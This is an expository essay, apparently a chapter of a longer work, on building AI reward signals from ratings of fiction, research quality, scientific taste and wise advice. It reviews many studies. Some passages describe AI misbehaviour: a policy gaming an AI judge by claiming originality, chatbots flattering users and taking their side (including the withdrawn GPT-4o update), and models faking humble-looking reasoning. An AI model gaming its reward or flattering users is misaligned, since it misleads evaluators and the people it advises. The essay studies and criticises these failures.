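In 2024 Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues published a related training method that prioritizes the groups with the largest errors. Coyne treats the method as an example of authority because it is justified by fairness to every group rather than by a better estimate of some fact.

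The result depends on how the developer groups the readers. If the two who loved story A form one group and the two who hated it form another, the lowest group average is 1 for story A and 3 for story B. If the developer groups the same four readers by age, and each group contains one admirer and one critic of story A, both groups average 3 for both stories and the rule ranks the stories equally. Scores also have to mean the same thing in every group. A group that never gives more than 2 will always seem the worst off, so training would serve that group alone.

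Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for judging toxic comments, lets a developer choose whose opinions count. A model predicts how each annotator would label a comment, and the developer decides which people sit on the jury and in what proportions. A jury for fiction could have three poets, three editors and six subscribers. The mix of raters is then at least visible, whereas in ordinary training it depends on who signed up to do the ratings.

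*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines a jury with personal weights. The policy generates several candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose the policy offers two nearly identical elegies and one comedy. If 60% of jurors prefer elegies but divide evenly between the two, the comedy wins a simple count of first choices with 40%. Under instant-runoff voting, one elegy is eliminated, its votes pass to the other, and that elegy wins with 60%. Freedman mostly uses instant-runoff voting because language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers.

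Freedman's proof of concept used simulated jurors with the moral outlooks of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Changing the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The study did not involve literature or real readers.

### What should the policy aim for?

Even a reward model that predicts all four ratings of story A perfectly doesn't determine what the policy should write, because reinforcement learning needs one number per draft. The developer has to choose a rule for combining the four predictions into a single reward. The table applies several such rules to the two stories.

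| What the policy maximises | Story A (5, 5, 1, 1) | Story B (3, 3, 3, 3) | Story it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 2.2 | 3 | B |
| Rating of the least happy reader | 1 | 3 | B |
| Taste of someone who loved A | 5 | 3 | A |
| Taste of someone who hated A | 1 | 3 | B |

Wang and colleagues used the rule in the second row to choose between chatbot answers. With 32 answers to choose from, it raised accuracy slightly, from 57.64% to 57.80%. Fang and colleagues used a more general version, in which the reward is a chosen percentile of the predicted distribution. Story A's reward is about 1.7 at the 25th percentile and about 4.3 at the 75th. Story B's is 3 at both, so the choice of percentile determines which story gets the higher reward.

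In the experiments, low percentiles gave better results. But another reward model scored the answers, giving each a single number, which couldn't show that some readers would have loved an answer the cautious rule rejected.

Subtracting points when a draft's scores are spread out is sensible if the spread comes from the reward model's own uncertainty, because drafts with uncertain scores are the most likely to be overrated. It is much harder to defend if the spread comes from disagreement among readers, because it will push a policy away from any story that some people can't stand, and that probably includes a good deal of the best fiction. Developers who want to penalize only the model's uncertainty need to estimate the two kinds of spread separately.

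The policy could also produce a range of stories. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three aims that people often run together. A system can cover the range of views that people hold, follow one perspective that a user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would give it:

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_people(y | x)

In the example, half the readers prefer story A and half prefer story B, so a policy that matched those shares would write each half the time, at random. The readers who loved story A would then give an average rating of 4 and the others 2, so the overall average would still be 3. If each reader could see both stories and choose, or if the system knew their taste, the overall average would rise to 4.

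It is unclear how far current models fall short of a useful range. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, rivers and weavers, and argued that training has to change. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, and different prompts reliably increased the measured variety. Neither study collected metaphors from people, so nobody knows how many of 750 people would also have written about a river.

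### Expertise, habit and several good answers

Some critics will object that experts' judgments should count for more than other readers'. If two experienced editors admire story A and two people who rarely read fiction dislike it, they would say, a developer who wants to train a model to write well should listen to the editors. Amabile takes this view in a passage quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), where she calls a product creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is.

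The objection is sound when raters are giving evidence of merit, but it is a reason to keep their ratings separate. A developer who does so can later decide to count only the editors' scores, which is impossible once everyone's scores have been averaged. Experts also disagree with each other, and they can all be wrong. In 1975 the writer Chuck Ross retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under another name. Houghton Mifflin praised its style but rejected it.

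Personal taste models may also narrow what people read, since they could please every reader while showing them only the kinds of things they already like. Hume's reader loves Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. A model fitted to that reader's choices at twenty would keep supplying Ovid, and might delay the discovery of Tacitus by years. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents the range of opinion in a population.

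We don't know how serious this risk is, because the experiments with personal reward models tested people's choices, or simulated choices, at one point in time, and nobody in them read personalised fiction for as long as a year. Developers could reduce the risk by sometimes offering a story that the model predicts will divide people with similar taste, and by letting readers turn personalisation off.

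Readers can split over which answer is best without any conflict of taste or values. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three AI answers to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose the best. For a question about the year of independence, for example, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to a majority, but training on a single winner would have kept only one.

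The 79% figure doesn't show that people agreed about which answers were acceptable. Each prompt had only three raters, and they accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The acceptance rate is more informative, because it means that people typically found about two of the three answers good enough.

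The study covered practical and cultural questions, not fiction, but requests for stories seem even more likely to have several good answers. Someone who picks an elegy over a comedy may have enjoyed both. Developers could find out by asking which of the two the reader was glad to have read and allowing "both" and "neither" as answers.

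## Can scholarly insight and wisdom be learned from scores?

Readers usually know soon after finishing a story whether they are glad they read it, but the value of a research idea, or of advice about a marriage or a career, may take years to become clear. An immediate score for such an idea or advice is therefore partly a forecast. Published articles are the easiest case, because experts have already judged many of them.

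### Scoring articles from their abstracts

British universities submit their best research to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), whose panels award each work up to four stars. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) reports the scores that three versions of ChatGPT gave to 107,212 of the submitted journal articles, from 34 fields. ChatGPT received the REF's guidance but only the title and abstract of each article. It often gives the same text different scores, so Thelwall averaged five attempts.

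Thelwall could not check GPT-4o's scores article by article, because the REF destroys its scores for individual works and publishes only the spread of stars for each department. So he gave every article the average score of its department's journal articles. If a history department averaged 3.1 stars, its best and worst articles both count as 3.1. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4o's scores correlated with these averages at 0.42 across all fields, compared with 0.22 for citation rates adjusted for field and year.

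Even a perfect judge of articles could not reach a correlation of 1 on this test, because quality varies within departments. In clinical medicine the ceiling is only about 0.23, which means that about 5% of the variation in scores (0.23 squared) lies between departments. Yet a program that knew only which department wrote each article and that department's average score would reach 1. In one field a correlation was above the ceiling, and Thelwall suggests that ChatGPT may be better at assessing departments than articles, perhaps because some strong departments have specialities that it tends to score highly.

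ChatGPT-5 mini, the newest model in the study, did better still. For departments' average scores, it matched the panels more closely than citations did in 31 of the 34 fields, and its highest correlation was 0.905. Averaging over a department cancels many errors, so a high correlation at that level is weak evidence of accuracy on any single article.

The evidence is weakest in the humanities. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the stand-in in every field except Classics, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's did so in every field except Classics and Theology. Both fields have few articles, so these exceptions could be due to chance. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2025) used a smaller sample of up to 200 articles per field. Its correlations ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology and neuroscience, apart from a slightly negative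 one in clinical medicine that was positive in the larger study. The articles came from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments, which tends to raise correlations, so 0.08 is a poor result for philosophy.

The low correlation in philosophy may not mean that ChatGPT judges it badly. If philosophy departments differ little in average quality, even a good judge would get a low correlation. The gap between the humanities and the sciences is also much smaller when ChatGPT scores departments' descriptions of their research environment. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) found a correlation with the panels of 0.63 in the arts and humanities and 0.71 in medicine and the life sciences. But none of the article studies include books, in which humanities scholars publish much of their most important work.

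### What is ChatGPT judging?

Reading the whole article does not reliably help ChatGPT judge its quality. In *Evaluating research quality with large language models*, which used 51 of Thelwall's own articles, ChatGPT did best with only the title and abstract. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) tested physics papers and found that the full text made no difference to how well ChatGPT predicted reviewers' scores for originality and significance. The full text improved its predictions for clarity but worsened those for validity, the quality that is hardest to check without it. One possible exception is Gemini 1.5 Flash, which showed signs of doing better with the full text in *Is Google Gemini better than ChatGPT at evaluating research quality?* (Thelwall, 2025).

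An abstract is the authors' own case for their work. It shows what they studied, how ambitious they were and what they think they found. A model trained on millions of abstracts can probably infer a lot from that, but not whether the archive supports the argument. Full texts contain the evidence, but these models don't seem to weigh it well. According to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), full texts generally raise the scores without making them more accurate, perhaps because the models can't follow complex methods and treat the amount of detail as a sign that the methods are good.

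If ChatGPT's scores depend on how authors present their work, style should affect them. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared the wording of 99,277 REF abstracts with ChatGPT's scores and with the departmental averages of the REF panels' scores. In philosophy, ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.21 with both abstract length and syllables per word. The figures were 0.19 and 0.15 in English literature, and 0.22 and 0.19 in history. The departmental averages showed no such pattern. They were slightly lower for abstracts that were harder to read, with correlations of −0.11 in philosophy and English and −0.16 in modern languages.

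Part of this contrast could come from using departmental averages as a stand-in, as Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge in the accepted version of the paper. Averaging over departments pulls correlations towards zero, so weaker correlations for the panels prove little. But averaging alone shouldn't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, so the humanities results are stronger evidence than the rest. For 3,000 articles in medicine and the life sciences, the researchers also had scores for individual articles, and complex style was again more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with these. However, the individual scores were estimates by Thelwall, an information scientist.

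Authors can also say that their work is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the same articles for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts. These abstracts scored about 0.1 stars higher on average, and in 30 of the 34 fields the gap was largest for originality. Perhaps the research really was more original. Experiments that keep the research the same are a better test of whether the wording affects scores, and Kousha and Thelwall describe several. In one, AI models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally gave the bolder versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower ones.

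In another result they cite, from 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, human panels were more likely to fund the ones that reviewers had rated as novel. GPT-4o did not favor those proposals when it compared the same set in pairs. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes to train a model to have original ideas because, together with the rewriting experiment, it suggests that AI judges may reward claims of originality more reliably than originality itself. A policy trained on such scores could raise its reward most easily by claiming to be original.

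### Rival schools

Scholars also disagree about what counts as insight. A sociologist who models survey data and one who analyses discourse may each think the other's work is worthless. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, took 1,490 articles from eight pairs of rival schools in sociology. They had ChatGPT score each article as a neutral assessor, a follower of the article's own school, or a follower of the rival school. In some versions they also told it to oppose the other side.

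When ChatGPT acted as a follower of a school, it scored that school's articles only slightly higher than it did when neutral. When it acted as an opponent, it sometimes gave them much lower scores. The researchers had let ChatGPT choose the schools and write the database searches to ensure that it knew the schools, but sociologists would not recognise at least one of the eight disputes. A second study addressed this by using five pairs of schools that were defined more carefully.

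The experiment shows how easily an instruction can make a judge favour one school. It doesn't show that the neutral instruction is fair, and it is hard to see how any experiment could, because that would require knowing how good each school's work really is, which is what the schools disagree about. If a rubric defined rigour as "results that others can reproduce", the first sociologist would think it neutral, the second would think it biased against their school, and a policy trained on it would learn to write for one side.

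### Learning taste from citations

Researchers often speak of taste, meaning a sense of which problems are worth working on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to train it directly. They define the potential impact of a paper as the citations it can expect over all future years:

impact = expected citations in year 1 + year 2 + year 3 + …

Scientific Judge is a reward model made by training a language model to predict which of two papers had more citations. The training data consisted of 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers on arXiv, an online archive used mostly by scientists and mathematicians. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

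The researchers then used this judge to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. The policy reads a recent paper's title and abstract and proposes several follow-up ideas, each written as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

The judge learned its task well. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy before and after training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

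| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The judge also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about closely similar topics, so it hasn't merely learned to recognise famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. But the same training improved its predictions of online attention, which suggests it has learned what people in a field find interesting, whether or not the interest lasts.

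The evidence that training gave the model better ideas is weaker. Three other AI models compared its ideas with those it produced before training, and preferred the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the model with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about three-quarters of the gain came without learning anything from citations. Training for the approval of almost any AI judge may make ideas look better to other AI judges. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

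Citations have familiar faults as a measure of quality, and using them to train a policy adds new ones. The judge learned from finished papers, whose abstracts report results, but the policy's abstracts describe work that nobody has done. An idea that sounds like a highly cited paper therefore gets the same reward whether it would succeed or fail in the laboratory.

Citations also arrive late for some of the best work. Biologists mostly ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas until 1900, and a model trained on papers' first few years of citations would have learned to rate it low. Some useful work never gets many citations. A careful experiment that shows a popular method doesn't work may keep a hundred people from wasting a year on it, and most of them will never cite it. If many laboratories trained their models on the same citation data, the models might also all recommend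 the same few directions, which would make each direction less worth pursuing.

Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are also a kind of joint verdict, but Hume's judges were assessing merit, while a researcher may cite a paper only because a passage needs a reference.

### Comparing ideas with what researchers did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested taste by measuring how closely AI proposals resemble the work researchers went on to do. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared these with papers that appeared between January and August 2026.

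They compared both the sources and the ideas. For the ideas, a language model reduced each proposal and paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. An AI judge then checked which parts matched. Rare matches count for more, with the weight of each part given by:

weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on this part)

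If half of all papers share their type of contribution with a similar paper, type of contribution has a weight of 1. If one in sixteen papers shares its research plan with a similar paper, the research plan has a weight of 4.

On average, the proposals reached 26% of the human level for sources and 18% for ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, and it is also low. In research on machine-learning systems, for example, it was 13.6% for ideas, so researchers rarely duplicate each other's plans either. The proposals often shared a problem or motivation with human papers but seldom a concrete approach. Giving the models a map of the field, or having them write up to 17 times as many proposals, did not close the gap.

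Resemblance to other people's work is an odd way to define taste, because a proposal that nobody else thought of could be a missed opportunity. The researchers therefore asked experts to review proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in likelihood of success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably not missed opportunities.

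The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since researchers publish plans that worked and drop the others. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, often matched more human ideas than newer models did, which is hard to explain if the matching score measures taste. The comparison also included cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

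A better test is to carry out the ideas, and Chenglei Si and colleagues published such a test in 2025. Reviewers who read only the proposals had rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper. After the researchers carried out the ideas, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

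### One researcher's taste

Good scientists may want different things from an idea, so some researchers have trained a separate reward model for each person. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with specialists in quantum algorithms. Their system first scores every proposal on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity, and these scores are the same for everyone. It then weights each criterion for the individual researcher, as personalised reward models do for readers, to predict which of two proposals that researcher will prefer. It also learns adjustments for preferences that fixed weights can't express, such as caring about generality only when a proposal is theoretical.

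Each of seven researchers supplied just 15 comparisons, so the system starts from weights that fit researchers in general and adjusts them only as much as the individual's choices require. It captured sharply different tastes, including opposite choices on the same pair. In a trial with an interactive tool, the personal rankings also brought up more of the proposals that people then opened, refined or pursued. This shows that the system found proposals that interested people, but not whether those proposals deserved their interest.

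Fan and colleagues also use hindsight to correct the written scoring guide. During training, a "teacher" model is given information about how research turned out, including later papers, reviews and citations, and uses it to revise the guide. If a proposal scored high for novelty only because it included a claim of novelty, the teacher can revise the guide to require stronger evidence. The model that applies the guide is given only what was known at the time, and a filter rejects any correction that reveals the outcome.

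In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained policies to suit individuals. Two doctoral researchers and three AI models each rated 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a reward model on each set of ratings. The table shows how often some of these reward models ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater.

| Whose ratings | Model of researcher 1 | Model of researcher 2 | Model of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model of Gemini 3.7 Flash |
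|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.1% | 60.3% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

Each person's reward model worked almost as well for the other person, and the same was true of the two AI raters. But the AI raters' reward models did little better than guessing at predicting what the people liked, and one did worse. The set-up may explain some of this, because the AI raters' reward models were also given a literature review and the people's were not. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments like Tong and colleagues', in which AI models judge whose ideas are better.

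The method also has a direct answer to persuasive wording. Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in neutral terms, removing promotional language and unjustified certainty while keeping the scientific content. Training then applies the score to the original text. A policy that calls its idea groundbreaking gains nothing, because the word is gone before the reward model reads the idea. A separate AI judge subtracts points for faults such as inventing a gap in the literature, repeating existing work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out:

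reward = predicted taste of the neutral version − penalties for faults, format and length

To see what each part contributed, the team removed one part at a time and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI raters, to compare the results with the full method's on 76 requests. It preferred the full method 69 times when the fault-finding judge was missing, 51 times when the taste model was missing and 45 times when the neutral rewriting was missing. The last margin could be chance. The people themselves preferred their personal policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could also easily be chance.

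Neutral rewriting is a sensible safeguard for proposed experiments, because an experiment stays the same when it is described in plainer words. It would work less well in the humanities. When a critic finds the right phrase for how a poem changes direction, the phrase may be the insight, and a neutral version would lose it.

### How psychologists rate wisdom

Advice is harder to score than research because it isn't cited or judged by panels. But psychologists have tried to measure wisdom since the 1980s, when Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development began asking people to think aloud about difficult situations. In one, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and the participant says what the girl should consider and do. Trained raters then score the transcript from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria.

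| Criterion | What raters look for |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowing about human nature and how lives tend to go |
| Procedural knowledge | Knowing how to weigh goals, handle conflict and give advice |
| Lifespan contextualism | Considering the person's age, family, culture and historical period |
| Value relativism | Recognising that people have different values and priorities |
| Uncertainty | Admitting what nobody can know, and planning for it |

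Participants get a low score for saying flatly that no 15-year-old girl should marry, and a high score for agreeing that it is usually a bad idea but asking whether the girl is dying, has lost her parents or lives in a culture with different customs.

At least two raters apply each criterion, and each rater learns only one, so that an impressive answer doesn't automatically earn high marks on all five. The Berlin group reported reliabilities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the single criteria, and higher still for the average of all five. These are far higher than the reliabilities of journal reviewers, but the group had trained its raters on shared examples and combined their scores. The figures show that people can learn to apply this definition of wisdom consistently, but not whether the definition is right.

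The group had some evidence that its method measured wisdom. In a 1995 study, people whom others had nominated as wise did about as well as clinical psychologists, who had been the best performers until then. Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, objected in 2004 that the method measures knowledge about life rather than wisdom. She argued that wisdom is a quality of people that shows in how they live, so a transcript can contain only what a wise person knows.

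Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo studies how people reason about particular conflicts. His coders look for signs that someone recognises the limits of their own knowledge, considers other people's points of view, expects that things may change and seeks compromise. In 2014, he and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, and that the difference disappeared when they thought about their own case as an outsider would. If wisdom depends this much on the situation, a single score for a person or a model omits much of that variation.

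### Does AI give wise advice, or advice that sounds wise?

A language model can easily do very well by these criteria. Few people answering on the spot think to ask which culture the girl lives in, but a chatbot can mention culture, family, other points of view and uncertainty in every answer. The criteria separate wiser people from less wise ones because people find it difficult to think of such things, so the scores may tell us little about a system that does it easily. Training a model to raise the scores would further encourage it to mention everything, even when someone in danger needs one clear instruction.

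Tests of AI advice have mostly asked readers for their impressions. In 2023 Piers Howe and colleagues at the University of Melbourne took 50 questions from advice columns and showed readers the columnist's answer beside ChatGPT's. Readers rated ChatGPT's as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans found GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly more thoughtful, trustworthy and correct than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist* column in *The New York Times*. The AI advice may have been better, but readers in both studies judged it without having to follow it.

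There is stronger evidence that people reward the wrong thing. Also in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a version that readily took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Grossmann's coders would have marked these changes as a loss of wisdom, and a reward model trained on the participants' ratings would have reinforced them.

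Something like this happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Grossmann, Samuel Johnson and a group of AI researchers and psychologists that includes Yoshua Bengio propose a different aim, metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. They argue that AI mostly lacks it. A wise system would notice when a problem is beyond its knowledge, ask for other perspectives and choose a strategy to fit the situation. They discuss how one might train and test for this, and think tests should assess a model's reasoning as well as its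 conclusions. Such tests would make it harder to score well with a list of stock considerations, but a model could still do so by learning to write reasoning that looks humble.

### Waiting for the outcome

The obvious remedy is to wait and see how the advice turns out. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with more than 2,000 people. Most of those who discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But after two or three weeks, the group's well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Readers' immediate impressions of the advice would probably not have predicted this result, though a few weeks is a short time in which to judge a change of career.

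Training on how advice turns out would be very slow. Someone who leaves a job never finds out how staying would have gone, so one case is almost no evidence of whether the advice was good. To compare just two ways of advising, researchers would have to randomly assign large groups of people to each. If the better advice raised satisfaction a year later by a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from millions of scored outputs in a single training run.

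Outcomes can also mislead raters. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described the same decisions to different people, sometimes with a good result and sometimes with a bad one. People thought the decision itself was better when it had turned out well, even though the person making it had known the same things in both cases. So a rater who learns that a new business failed may mark down sound advice to start it. Fan and colleagues' system guards against a version of this problem by using hindsight only to improve the scoring guide. One could try the same with advice by following up many cases and asking which considerations the advisers should have raised, given what they knew at the time.

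For some decisions, it isn't clear whose verdict should count. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that having a child can change what a person cares about. Someone who asks for advice about having a child may therefore judge the result by different values after becoming a parent, and a follow-up survey would record only that later judgment.

No one seems to have run the experiment most needed here, which is to train one model on ratings of wisdom and another on ordinary preferences, have each advise a large group of people, and follow those people for a year or more. Until someone does, a high score for wisdom shows only that a model's advice has the features that raters associate with wise people.
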